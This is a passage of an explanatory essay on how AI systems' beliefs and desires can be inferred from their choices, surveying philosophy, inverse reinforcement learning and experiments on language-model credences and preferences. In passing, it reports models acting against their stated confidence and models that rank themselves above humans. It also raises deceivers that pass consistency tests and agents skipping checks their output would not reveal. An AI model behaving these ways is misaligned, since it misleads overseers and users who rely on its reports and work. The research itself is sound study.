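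Lewis also didn't think we could read Karl's preferences off his choices. Elliott objects to the usual idea that Karl prefers one option to another if he would choose it when only those two were available, because removing options can change what someone believes. Suppose Karl is cycling along a two-lane path and sees another cyclist coming towards him in his lane. He would most like to change lanes, then to carry on and let the other cyclist go round him, and lastly to stop. If he finds that he can't change lanes, he may conclude that the other cyclist can't either, and so he stops. The usual idea would wrongly imply that he had preferred stopping to carrying on. Similarly, if testers disable an AI travel agent's flight-booking tool to discover its second choice, the agent may infer that the airport has closed.

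Lewis asked instead how Karl would act if he had different *evidence*. The two bettors illustrate the difference, since news about the chance of winning separated A from B.

Elliott corrects two further misreadings of Lewis. Lewis thought that the right interpretation makes Karl roughly rational, not as rational as possible, because in ordinary psychology we expect people to be only roughly rational. He also thought that Karl's own behaviour does not always settle what Karl believes. If Karl is in a state that, in most people, plays the role of believing oneself a fool, he may believe himself a fool even if nothing he does suggests it. So Lewis was not an interpretationist of the simple kind that Hattiangadi and Stefánsson criticise.

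This is a good defence of Lewis, but it doesn't help anyone who hopes to determine beliefs and desires from choices alone. In the 2021 paper, Elliott argues that choices determine them even less than Lewis thought. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* applies the same worry to Chalmers's proposal for "thought logging", which would translate what goes on inside an AI system into a running list of its attitudes. If several incompatible lists fit equally well, which one we get will depend on what the interpreter chooses. The abstract concludes that we must either give up interpretationism or justify stricter constraints.

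### Inferring rewards from a policy

Machine-learning researchers met a version of this problem when they tried to build systems that learn what people want by watching them. In reinforcement learning, a programmer specifies a *reward function*, which assigns a number to what happens, and the system searches for a *policy* (a rule for what to do in each situation) that earns as much reward as possible. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers the reward function from the policy. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. This set always includes some useless reward functions. For example, if the reward is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* notes.

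Suppose a robot in a hallway can go to the kitchen or the bedroom, each one step away, and always goes to the kitchen. Any reward function that values the kitchen at least as much as the bedroom explains this. We can learn more by moving the rooms. Suppose each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by a tenth. If the robot still goes to the kitchen when it is three steps away and the bedroom is one, the bedroom is worth at most 0.81 times as much as the kitchen. If it goes to the bedroom when the kitchen is five steps away, the bedroom is worth at least 0.66 times as much. More tests would narrow the range further, but they could never show whether the kitchen is worth 1 or 100, because multiplying both rewards by 100 doesn't change what the robot does.

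Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved a more general result for agents whose choices include a certain kind of randomness. An observer can recover such an agent's reward by watching it pursue that reward in two sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount rates.

All this assumes that the agent is good at getting what it wants. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It treats a person as a pair, (*p*, *R*), where *R* is the reward function and *p* is a *planner*, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner includes all the person's biases, limitations and false beliefs. We observe only the policy, *p*(*R*), and want to recover both *p* and *R*.

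For any policy and any reward function whatever, some planner connects them. Armstrong and Mindermann give three pairs that fit any policy:

- The person wants nothing, and has a planner that produces this policy whatever the reward.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what the policy says in each situation, and nothing otherwise, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
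- The person is penalised for doing exactly what the policy says, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

We can't dismiss these three pairs as contrived by appealing to scientists' usual preference for the simplest theory that fits. A theory's simplicity can be measured by the length of the shortest computer program that states it. Any pair that fits produces the policy, so none can be much simpler than the policy itself, and each of the three adds only a line or two to the policy's program. A realistic account of a person's desires and biases will probably be longer. Even if we found it, reversing both the reward and the planner would give an almost equally short program that describes the person as wanting the exact opposite and being exactly wrong about how to get it.

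So a travel agent that gets its user to every meeting might want her to attend, or it might want her to miss them all and be very bad at arranging this. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need "normative assumptions" about what people want or how rational they are, which we can't get from observation. They point out that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, so people must share some assumptions of this kind. Lewis's principles of humanity would be an example.

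### Predicting an AI in a new environment

Safety testers need to know what an AI system will do in situations where nobody has tested it. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out how much its past behaviour can tell them, under four assumptions:

- The AI behaves as if guided by a *world model*, which states how each variable depends causally on others. It need not contain anything that looks like one.
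- It makes whichever decision has the highest expected utility according to that model.
- It is *grounded*, meaning that its beliefs about what each decision would lead to match what really happens in the training environment.
- Observers can see the utility that it is trying to maximise.

Under the last assumption, the observers already know the AI's goal and need to infer only its beliefs, but they may still be unable to do so.

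A hypothetical medical AI chooses between two treatments. Patients fall into five equally common types, but nobody can tell which type a patient is. Blood pressure is recorded as 0 or 1.

| Type | Blood pressure | With treatment 0 | With treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Ill | Well |
| 2 | 0 | Ill | Well |
| 3 | 0 | Well | Ill |
| 4 | 1 | Well | Well |
| 5 | 0 | Ill | Ill |

An AI learns that treatment 1 works for 60 per cent of patients and treatment 0 for 40 per cent, so it prefers treatment 1. A hospital wants to use the AI for patients who also take a drug that sets their blood pressure to 1. Which treatment will the AI choose?

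The drug changes nothing for types 1 and 4. Treatment 0 works for one of these types, or 20 per cent of all patients, and treatment 1 works for both, or 40 per cent. Nobody has seen the other three types with a blood pressure of 1, so the AI could believe anything about them. It could therefore expect treatment 0 to work for anywhere from 20 to 80 per cent of patients, and treatment 1 for anywhere from 40 to 100 per cent. Bellot and colleagues describe two world models that agree with everything in the table. In one, treatment 1 works for 80 per cent of patients and treatment 0 for 20 per cent. In the other, treatment 0 works for 80 per cent and treatment 1 for 40 per cent.

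Their first theorem generalises this reasoning. Let *Y* be the utility, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let *z* be the value that the intervention gives to some variable, such as a blood pressure of 1. Observers can be sure that the AI will not choose decision *b* if and only if there is another decision *a* for which

E(*Y* | *z*, *a*) × P(*z* | *a*) > E(*Y* | *z*, *b*) × P(*z* | *b*) + 1 − P(*z* | *b*).

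The left-hand side is the worst that *a* could be, assuming it fails in every case where *z* did not occur in training. The right-hand side is the best that *b* could be, assuming it succeeds in all of them. (If the AI also sees another feature of the patient, the theorem divides each side by the largest share of patients who might have that feature.) In the medical example, ruling out treatment 0 would require 0.4 to be more than 0.2 + 0.6, but it falls short by 0.4. The condition for ruling out treatment 1 falls short by 0.8.

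Whether we can predict the AI's decision depends on how often *z* occurred in training. Suppose 90 per cent of the patients already had a blood pressure of 1, and the successes in this group amounted to 80 per cent of all patients for treatment 1 and 20 per cent for treatment 0. The AI would certainly not choose treatment 0, because 0.8 is more than 0.2 plus the 0.1 of patients outside the group. If the inequality fails, there are always two world models that fit all the data but under which different decisions are best, so further analysis of the same data couldn't settle which decision the AI would make.

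The AI's decisions are even harder to predict if it learns that something about blood pressure has changed but not what. Bellot and colleagues prove that observers then can't rule out any decision, whatever behaviour they have seen.

They also consider what the AI believes about fairness. On one definition, the AI regards a decision as fair to a patient if it believes the patient would have done equally well as a member of another group. Suppose a treatment works for 70 per cent of one group. The AI might believe that belonging to the other group would have lowered their success rate by as much as 70 percentage points or raised it by as much as 30. Whatever the success rate, this range includes zero and is 100 points wide, so observers can never conclude that the AI believes its decisions are unfair, or that it believes they are close to fair.

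The medical AI's beliefs about harm are a little easier to determine. Under the definition used, a treatment harms a patient if the patient would have done better with the alternative. The AI could believe that choosing treatment 1 over treatment 0 harms anywhere between 0 and 40 per cent of patients.

Bellot and colleagues then relax the assumptions. If the AI's beliefs about the training environment may be slightly wrong, by up to 0.1 on a standard measure, the two shortfalls grow from 0.4 and 0.8 to 0.55 and 0.88. The AI may also have learned a goal that only resembles the intended one. If its measure of health agrees with the intended measure at least 90 per cent of the time when the patient is well by the intended measure, the shortfalls could be as large as 0.64 and 0.82. Observers cannot predict anything if they don't know how the two goals are related.

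### Which limits survive an intervention

Some of these results limit only what we can learn by watching without intervening. We can tell the two bettors apart by giving them one piece of news, and we can narrow down what the robot wants by moving the rooms. Bellot and colleagues prove that the limits on what the medical AI could do next are tighter if it has been grounded in several environments where experimenters set some of the variables themselves.

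Experiments could even reveal the AI's beliefs about fairness, if experimenters can change the relevant attribute, such as a patient's postcode. Suppose half the patients live in each of two areas, and 80 per cent of those in the first do well. If moving everyone there produced a success rate of 70 per cent, then 60 per cent of the patients from the second area must have done well after moving. An AI's beliefs would have to include this conclusion if they matched the results. The uncertainty about harm would remain, because nobody can give the same patient both treatments from the same starting point.

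Armstrong and Mindermann's result also holds however we change the agent's situation. They assume that we already know the whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, so another test adds nothing. To make progress, we would have to change the agent's goal while leaving its planner alone, or the reverse. If the agent behaved differently with a new goal, we could reject the theory that it wants nothing and would do the same whatever the reward. But we could still describe it as wanting the opposite of each goal and choosing the actions that least satisfy that desire, unless we had some independent way to tell which goal we had given it.

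Elliott's 2021 paper reaches a similar conclusion about credences. For example, three possible worlds might look the same to an agent, and it might behave the same way in each. Each column below gives the agent's credences in these worlds, followed by the values it places on them.

| World | First agent | Second agent | Third agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1, 3 | 0.3, 7 | 0.3, 9 |
| 2 | 0.2, 6 | 0.3, 7 | 0.2, 6 |
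| 3 | 0.3, 9 | 0, 5 | 0.1, 3 |

If we average the values, weighted by the credences, we get 7 for all three agents. No evidence distinguishes the worlds, so the agents will keep making the same choices. If we could exchange the first two agents' values without changing their credences, the average would become 6 for the first agent and 4.5 for the second, which might lead them to act differently. But if the first and third agents exchanged values instead, both averages would be 5. Those two agents have the same numbers attached to different worlds, and even an experimenter who could change beliefs and desires separately couldn't tell them apart by their behaviour.

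## Whether one inferred degree of belief predicts many decisions

An agent's choices alone aren't enough to separate its beliefs from its desires, but experimenters can make the problem easier by stating the payoffs. If a user tells the travel agent exactly how much she would lose by missing a meeting, and the agent accepts this, its bookings should depend mainly on how likely it thinks a delay is. Smolin and Wilder used this approach to test whether a single number, interpreted as a degree of belief, predicts a language model's answers to many questions about the same case.

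### Sixteen questions about one unknown

They gave nine language models 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model reads a patient's profile, with details such as age, diabetes and high blood pressure, and judges whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In the second, it reads the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out which of them is secretly a werewolf, and judges whether a given player is one. In the third, it reads the materials of a social science experiment and predicts whether one group of participants gave a higher average answer than another.

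Each case has one unknown, and the model answers sixteen questions about it. Three ask how likely it is, as a number between 0 and 1, as one of five ranges, or as a phrase from "very unlikely" to "very likely". Another asks for a decision without stating any payoffs, such as whether to screen the patient. The other twelve state what is at stake in one of three ways:

- Screen the patient if the probability of kidney disease is at least 10 per cent.
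- Decide whether to screen, given that missing a patient with the disease costs nine times as much as screening one without it.
- Accept or decline a bet that gains 9 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise.

The right choice is the same under all these framings, because the loss ÷ (win + loss) rule that separated the two bettors gives this bet a threshold of 10 per cent. Smolin and Wilder used gains of 2, 4, 9 and 19 points, which give thresholds of 33.3, 20, 10 and 5 per cent.

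### Inferring a degree of belief from the answers

Their statistical model assumes that one hidden number, *z*, lies behind all sixteen answers to a case. The reported probabilities scatter around *z*. Each decision has a threshold, *t*, at which the language model is equally likely to answer yes or no, and a steepness, *b*, which must be positive. If we convert probabilities into odds, so that a probability of 1/3 becomes odds of 0.5, then

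odds of a yes = (odds of *z* ÷ odds of *t*)ᵇ.

Suppose *t* is 1/3 and *b* is 4. If *z* is 0.5, its odds are 1, which is twice the odds of *t*, so the odds of a yes are 2⁴ = 16 and the model answers yes about 94 per cent of the time. If *z* is 0.2, the odds of a yes are 1/16 and the model answers yes about 6 per cent of the time. With a *b* of 1, these percentages would be 67 and 33, so a low *b* means that the model's choices depend only loosely on its credence.

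Smolin and Wilder estimated the thresholds and steepnesses from most of the cases and kept a fifth for testing. For each test case, they inferred *z* from the three probability reports and used it to predict the thirteen decisions. They then inferred *z* from the decisions and used it to predict the reports.

Because *b* is positive, a yes always becomes more likely as *z* rises. Without some restriction of this kind, the exercise would prove very little, since one number can encode anything. A value of 0.371 could stand for "screen, decline the first bet, accept the second" and so on. Thirteen yes-or-no decisions have 8,192 possible patterns of answers. If each decision switches from no to yes just once, at its own threshold, at most fourteen of those patterns remain. (The choices are noisy, so other patterns do occur, but the statistical model treats them as less likely.)

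The restriction also follows from how beliefs and desires are supposed to guide action. Each extra percentage point of credence in kidney disease raises the expected value of the bet above by 0.1 points. If an agent became less willing to accept the bet as it grew more confident of winning, it could not be acting on that credence and those payoffs.

### How well the number predicts

Smolin and Wilder mainly measured success by *concordance*. Among pairs of cases in which a language model gave different answers to the same question, concordance is the share that the prediction puts in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction 1. For the most capable models, concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for roughly 60 to 90 per cent of the variance in the answers. Less capable models scored much lower.

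Smolin and Wilder also ran a harder test, predicting kinds of decision that they had not used to fit the statistical model. They fitted it to two of the framings and predicted the third, did the same with domains, or changed both framing and domain at once. Predictions stayed highly accurate for the best AI models, explaining about 60 to 80 per cent of the variance, but became much worse for weaker ones.

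They also made the statistical model more flexible by letting the relationship between *z* and the choices curve and by adding a second hidden number. The second number could have captured, for example, a reluctance to act that varied from patient to patient. In all 27 combinations of model and domain, the predictions were nearly identical to those from one number.

For the best models, Smolin and Wilder found that a single reported probability gave over 90 per cent of the above-chance predictive performance they got from using all the other answers. This doesn't show that a model correctly applies the stated rule to the probability it reports, and weaker models often did not. Their thresholds differed from the instructed ones and changed with the framing. Many needed a higher credence to accept a bet than to follow the equivalent rule, which one might call risk aversion in a person. GPT-5.6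 Terra, one of the strongest models in the study, came much closer to the instructed thresholds in all three framings. Smolin and Wilder suggest that weaker models have degrees of belief but don't necessarily hold them as probabilities.

### The same model after different reasoning

Two instances of one model may reason differently about the same patient. To measure the effect, Smolin and Wilder had two mid-range models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, write five separate passages of reasoning about each of thirty cases per domain, without asking them for a number. They then asked for a probability five times after each passage. Typically, about half of the variation in a model's answers to the same case came from which passage it had written.

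They then repeated the sixteen questions after each of twenty passages per case. Answers given after the same passage generally predicted each other better than answers given after different passages did, sometimes by a large margin, but even answers given after different passages predicted each other better than chance. The instances therefore seem to share some beliefs, presumably because they have the same weights and case description, and to acquire the rest as they reason.

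### Is the number a belief or a proxy?

The thirteen decisions depend on the stated payoffs as well as on the inferred credence, so one number can account for them all without indicating a single proxy state. An agent that has a credence of 0.15 and follows the payoffs will accept the bets that gain 9 or 19 points and decline those that gain 2 or 4. A detector that merely reacted to patients who looked ill would give the same answer to all four. In the strongest models, then, the inferred number behaves like a belief that combines with something else to produce a choice, as we would expect of a belief-desire complex.

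Not every experiment supports this. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models that give useful estimates of their own confidence mostly don't abstain more often when the penalty for a wrong answer rises. Their behaviour looks more like a habit of answering, which training may well have encouraged. A model could have a belief-desire complex in one kind of task and a habit in another.

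One number might also predict the answers well simply because they all depend on the same patient profile. Sixteen separate programs, each trained to answer one of the questions, would all respond to the patient's diabetes and high blood pressure, so one number would predict their answers quite well too. The experiment with reasoning passages is some evidence against this explanation. Answers that follow the same passage agree better than answers that follow different passages, and the profile can't explain this because it is the same for every passage. Something that differs between instances must affect many of the answers at once, though it may be only the text of the passage.

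The evidence about desire is weaker than the evidence about belief. Payoffs in the prompt shift the model's threshold as a desire should, but the experimenters chose those payoffs. A model may follow them because it wants to do as the user asks, and the experiments neither vary nor measure that desire. The screening question that states no payoffs comes closest to measuring the model's own desires. If a model's threshold there were 0.1, it would be acting as if missing a case were nine times as bad as an unnecessary test, but it might equally be repeating clinical guidelines it had read.

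Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had four families of model choose between pairs of options with four attributes, such as two drugs that differed in efficacy, safety, durability and how reliably patients would take them. They told the models only to pick whichever would most improve patients' outcomes over five years, without saying how to weigh the attributes. Four fitted weights, one for each attribute, predicted about 80 per cent of new choices. But the attribute that the models named as mattering most was the one with the largest fitted influence only 61 per cent of the time. The weights also don't show whether a model that puts a heavy weight on safety cares about safety for its own sake or believes that safer drugs lead to better outcomes.

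Each of Smolin and Wilder's cases has only one unknown, so they did not test whether a model has a large set of beliefs. A second hidden number didn't help because all sixteen questions were about the same unknown. The travel agent's situation has at least two unknowns, whether the train will run and whether the meeting has moved online. Whether to book a flight depends on both, but whether to send a colleague to meet a visitor at the station depends only on the train. If the agent has separate beliefs about the train and the meeting, a second number should improve the predictions in cases like this. If it doesn't, that would be real evidence for a single proxy state.

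### Credences that leave something out

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) reach a less favourable conclusion in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, although Wilder is an author of both papers. They tested whether the probabilities that models *state* could be the beliefs they act on. Their only assumption about what the models want was that it depends on the action and on whether the patient is ill, and they allowed for some randomness in the choices.

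The first requirement is that a stated credence reflect all the information about the outcome that the model uses in its decision. Suppose a model gives each of a hundred patients a 40 per cent chance of heart disease and, when asked separately for diagnoses, diagnoses half of them with it. If 60 per cent of those it diagnosed turn out to be ill, but only 20 per cent of the others, the model must have used information that its stated credence left out. The second requirement is that as the stated credence rises, the model's choices shift towards actions that are relatively better if the patient is ill.

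Yamin and colleagues prove that if both requirements hold, some roughly rational agent with exactly those credences could have made the same choices. Like a representation theorem, this result shows only that the description fits the agent's choices. A sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could meet both requirements.

They tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical tasks. The models could diagnose a condition, rule it out or defer. All sixteen combinations of model and task failed the first requirement, although the failures were often small. Adding the model's action to its stated credence reduced the error in predicting who was ill by an average of 5 or 6 per cent for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, and by 15 per cent for Llama 4 Scout. The models did better on the second requirement, with choices clearly shifting in the right direction in nine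 combinations and clearly violating the requirement in only one.

This is compatible with Smolin and Wilder's results, because a model can act on a stable belief and still report it imprecisely. In the example above, the model might have had a credence of 0.6 for half of the patients and 0.2 for the others, but reported 0.4 for all of them. Its actions would then carry information that its reports did not. Smolin and Wilder avoid relying on any one report by inferring the credence from many answers. They then checked whether decisions carried information about the outcome beyond the inferred credence. On this different measure, the average violation was below 5 per cent for highly capable models. However, they had inferred the credence partly from the decisions they were checking, which makes the test easier to pass.

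### Bets against a stated belief

The most sharply conflicting results come from *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025), which tested seven models released in 2024 and 2025. The researchers asked the models how likely various future events were, then gave them the odds from a prediction market and 100 dollars to bet. A model that thinks an event has a 60 per cent chance should bet on it if the market price implies 45 per cent. At most 79 per cent of the time, a model bet on the side its stated confidence favoured, and the GPT models often bet against that side more than half the time. Most of the models had bet sensibly on a fair coin, so they understood the task.

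The models saw the market price only when they bet. A price based on at least a hundred forecasters is good evidence, so a model might reasonably lower its credence from 0.6 to 0.5 after seeing a price of 0.45. That explains a smaller bet but not a bet on the other side, since a price of 0.45 is no reason to drop below 0.45. But once a credence is that close to the price, a small change for some other reason could reverse the bet.

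Each model's choices of which side to bet on correlated at about 0.9 between two versions of the task with different instructions about risk. So I think the models probably formed fairly stable estimates when betting, but not the same ones they had given earlier. In Smolin and Wilder's experiment, every question about a case came with the same evidence, and the models reasoned before each answer.

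This can't be the whole explanation, because Pal and colleagues also found inconsistency when there was no market price. When they offered models a reliable search tool for trivia questions, the models were generally more likely to use it when less confident, but the relationship was only moderate, and almost absent for some models. The travel agent would show the same inconsistency if it doubted that the trains were running but didn't check.

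### Credences that break the rules of probability

A model's stated credences may be inconsistent with each other even if they predict what it does. Suppose a model puts a patient's chance of heart disease at 0.3, but puts it at 0.5 if he smokes and 0.1 if he doesn't, and puts the chance that he smokes at 0.25. The last three figures imply an overall chance of (0.25 × 0.5) + (0.75 × 0.1) = 0.2, not 0.3. Yamin and colleagues found that models' inconsistencies of this kind were generally much larger than those of a simple statistical predictor trained on the real data. The models whose credences best matched their actions were not necessarily the most consistent.

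Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, looked for credences that would let someone sell a model a set of bets on which it was certain to lose. For example, a model that gives two mutually exclusive events probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 should be willing to pay 1.10 for a pair of bets that can return at most 1. The researchers asked each model the questions both within one conversation and in separate conversations. The second test is stricter because it requires separate instances to agree. Smolin and Wilder found that instances of one model can end up with different beliefs, so a model could pass the first test and fail the second.

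Similar problems arise when models learn something new. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.3 that a strike will go ahead, and thinks the chance that the union will publish a picket rota is 0.8 if it does and 0.2 if it doesn't. If the rota appears, Bayes' rule requires the model to raise its credence in the strike to 0.24 ÷ (0.24 + 0.14), or about 0.63. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) compared models' updates with what Bayes' rule requires given the models' own probabilities. The updates were nearly Bayesian under some methods of having a model take in evidence, but under others the models seemed to use a learned rule of thumb.

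The rule of thumb often did better on the task than exact Bayesian calculation. A model whose estimate jumped to 0.8 on seeing the rota would be inconsistent with its own figures, but the estimate might be right about the strike. Chen and colleagues conclude that the probabilities the models start from describe the world poorly. If so, a model's explicit probabilities leave out some of what it has learned about evidence, much as Yamin and colleagues found that stated credences leave out information that affects decisions.

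How much this counts against ascribing beliefs depends on how much coherence belief requires. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) follows Davidson and Lewis in holding that an agent must be somewhat coherent to have beliefs at all. But people's credences are not perfectly coherent either. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' credences, though rarely exactly coherent, can generally be made so with modest adjustments.

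### Whether stronger models are more consistent

Model strength and the use of reasoning explain part of the disagreement. Smolin and Wilder found that more capable models did clearly better, and in Yamin and colleagues' tests the weakest model, Llama 4 Scout, had the largest average discrepancy. Filbry and colleagues found that models generally violate Bayes' rule without reasoning, but that modern reasoning models can calculate the correct credences exactly in problems with a known solution.

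But stronger models aren't always more consistent. Pal and colleagues measured how well models stuck to answers they were confident in when a user challenged them, on a scale where 1 is perfect consistency. GPT-4o mini scored 0.88, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model, scored 0.44. Across all their experiments, consistency had an average correlation of 0.51 with task performance and only 0.17 with how accurate the models' confidence was. These correlations are rough because only seven models were tested. The task also matters. DeepSeek R1 had one of the smallest average discrepancies in Yamin and colleagues' tests, but the largest of any model on the heart disease task.

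Smolin and Wilder's results may also not apply to agents that work for hours, because they tested only single decisions with all the evidence in one prompt. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) followed models through strategic games that required them to keep revising their beliefs. Early in the games, the updates measured inside the models were much closer to Bayesian than the ones the models stated, but the models' updating got worse as play went on. A travel agent that weighs the first strike alert sensibly might therefore handle the tenth one badly.

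## What language models want, and which entity wants it

For most of the decisions, Smolin and Wilder told their models what was at stake, so they could study the models' beliefs without finding out what the models wanted. The travel agent's user also told it what to do. If the agent wants anything, it might want her to be at the meeting, or it might want to do whatever users ask or to write what a helpful assistant would write. Any of these desires would lead it to book the flight, so the booking doesn't show which of them it has, if any.

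### One desire and millions of beliefs

Frankish (2024) argues in *What are large language models doing?* that language models have many beliefs but only one basic desire. Frankish applies Dennett's test for beliefs to a conversation with ChatGPT about Balzac's wedding. ChatGPT answered that Balzac married in Berdychiv, that he was not in Rome that day, and that his bride was in Berdychiv too. It also recommended Berdychiv to an imaginary fan who wanted to visit the town where Balzac married. Frankish thinks we could have predicted these answers only by ascribing to ChatGPT the belief that Balzac married in Berdychiv.

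Dennett's method ascribes to a system the desires it ought to have, given its needs. People inform, warn and advise each other because they are social animals who depend on cooperation. A language model has no needs, so Frankish sees no reason to say that it wants to inform or advise anyone. But to interpret the model at all, we must ascribe some desire that motivates its answers. A chess computer raises the same problem, and in that case the simplest solution is to say that it wants to play chess.

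Frankish therefore proposes that a language model wants to play the "chat game". In this one-player game, the player receives text from an unknown source and has to give replies that are cooperative by human standards, which means informative, truthful, relevant and clear. Instructions can change the rules for one session, for example by asking for fiction or verse. On this account, ChatGPT named Berdychiv because it wanted to play the game and believed that this was a good move. Its belief that Balzac had married there was part of its reason for thinking so. Frankish calls such systems "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", where "conative" means to do with desire.

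A system like this would still have a belief-desire complex, but its only underlying desire would be to make good moves. A different belief about the wedding would change its answer, but only because of that desire. Every difference between two sessions would result from a difference in belief, including beliefs about each session's rules. The travel agent would want its user to be at the meeting only as a means of making good moves.

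Frankish explains why we don't say that people, too, merely want to play the chat game. Their speech is part of a much larger body of behaviour, which we can predict only by ascribing many more desires to them. That was a clear difference between people and ChatGPT in 2024. Now that language models also book flights and repair software, the same reasoning supports ascribing more desires to them. Frankish could extend the game to cover bookings, since a model makes them by writing text. But if the rules require the model to do whatever will get the user to her meeting, it is hard to say how playing the game differs from wanting her to get there.

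The appeal to needs is also disputable. *AI Wellbeing* distinguishes *pure* interpretationism, which holds that a system has beliefs if it can be interpreted as having them, from *supplemented* interpretationism, which adds some background condition. One reason to add a condition is to avoid attributing beliefs and desires to thermometers. Having needs could be such a condition for desire, but then a system's behaviour would no longer be enough to determine what it wants.

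Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) attribute less to language models than Frankish does. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, they argue that a model's outputs have literal meaning only if the model has certain intentions, which it cannot plausibly have. Models that invent new names for new things, which Lederman and Mahowald discuss, are a possible counterexample. No earlier writer gave those names their meaning, but if the models had beliefs, desires and intentions, we could explain how the names refer to anything.

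### Rival hypotheses and role play

In *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025), Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman compare rival hypotheses about which desires best predict what ChatGPT does. An obvious candidate is the desire to predict the next word, since the first phase of training rewards that. Frankish objects that this hypothesis predicts almost nothing by itself. To predict the answers about Balzac from it, we would also need to ascribe extremely detailed beliefs about which words tend to follow which, and we might as well describe how the model works.

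The desire to play the chat game and the desire to help the user are harder to tell apart. Suppose the travel agent could spend ten more steps checking that its user has time to change planes, but its reply would look just as good without the check. Only the desire to help her would give it a reason to check.

*Role Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) suggests that the model has no desires of its own, and that a chatbot that says it wants to help is playing a character who wants to help. The paper illustrates this with the game of Twenty Questions. A person playing the game thinks of an object and then answers questions about it, but a model that says it has thought of an object may not have settled on one. If we ask it to reveal the object, then rewind the conversation and ask again, it may name a different object that fits all its earlier answers.

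This is good evidence that the model had no belief about which object it had chosen, but much weaker evidence that it wanted nothing, because any answer it might have given would have finished the game correctly. An actor who plays Macbeth doesn't want Duncan dead but may well want to give a good performance. Shanahan and colleagues also accept that role play can have real consequences. For example, an AI travel agent that only plays the part of an assistant still spends its user's money.

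### Marks of desire

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, take the opposite view, that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent with beliefs, desires and intentions. They start from the everyday observation that it answers questions, and argue that a system that can do this will normally have the other mental states that go with it. To look for reasons why it might lack desires, they use a list of marks of desire from a survey by the philosopher Tim Schroeder. Someone who desires something typically:

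- does what they believe is likely to bring it about;
- takes pleasure in its seeming to be so, and displeasure in its seeming not to be;
- tends to believe that it is good;
- attends to reasons for having it;
- notices information that bears on it.

Schroeder adds that creatures tend to desire what is good, what they need to survive and reproduce, and pleasure rather than pain. No single feature of desire is necessary. A state is a desire if it has enough of them, with "enough" left vague.

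The most obvious objection to attributing desires to language models is that they feel no pleasure. Cappelen and Dever reply that many human desires have little to do with pleasure. Dever, for example, wants to run another 50-kilometre race but takes no pleasure in the thought of having done so. *AI Wellbeing* also says that an agent could conceivably desire to do its duty without feeling any pleasure.

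They also reply, more boldly, that if desire does require pleasure, then our evidence that ChatGPT has desires is also evidence that it feels pleasure. This is unlikely to persuade a sceptic, who can argue instead that ChatGPT feels no pleasure and therefore has no desires. The reply works only if the evidence that ChatGPT has desires is stronger than the evidence that it feels no pleasure.

Cappelen and Dever think that ChatGPT has both lasting goals, such as answering questions helpfully, and passing ones, such as winning a particular game. The lasting goals can be ChatGPT's own even though training instilled them, just as children's interests are their own even when their parents instilled them. ChatGPT can also choose a goal. If we show it a chess position and ask it to decide whether to play to win or lose, it can pick one and play accordingly. It does so only because we asked, but people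 rarely choose their interests to serve some further interest in having them.

The chess example could be a good test for a belief-desire complex. A player who wants to lose needs the same knowledge of the position as one who wants to win, but would use it to find different moves. If a model that knows how to win can use that knowledge to lose efficiently in positions unlike its training positions, its knowledge and its goal are separate and work together. Asking a model what it wants is much less informative. When Cappelen and Dever asked Claude, it listed things like understanding users and correcting its mistakes, but a model trained to sound helpful might give that answer regardless of what it wanted.

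### Coherent choices between outcomes

If a language model has many desires, its choices should be consistent with one another. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. They drew the pairs from a list of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and presented each pair in both orders.

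They then looked for cycles, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*. A model that chose at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. The largest models did so in less than 1 per cent.

Mazeika and colleagues also assigned each outcome an average utility, μ, and a variance, σ², to allow for some inconsistency. The probability that a model prefers *x* to *y* is then

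P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations. For example, if *x* has an average utility one point higher than *y*, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84 per cent of the time. This description fitted larger models better. Some of the rankings were disturbing, and included models that valued themselves above humans.

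Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense". However, a system can rank outcomes consistently without wanting any of them. For example, a good historian could answer all the questions as Napoleon would have, with very few circular preferences. The questions also don't test beliefs, because the model only has to compare two outcomes, not work out how to bring one about.

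*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) raises the related objection that these are *stated* preferences, mostly about abstract or unrealistic outcomes. Economists usually put more weight on *revealed* preferences, which people show through their choices. The paper therefore has models choose between real tasks. It also reports that other researchers found only moderate coherence in models' revealed preferences.

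### When the preferred outcome depends on good work

Someone who wants a charity to receive money, and believes it will if they win an essay competition, has a reason to write a good essay. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tests whether language models respond to this combination of belief and desire.

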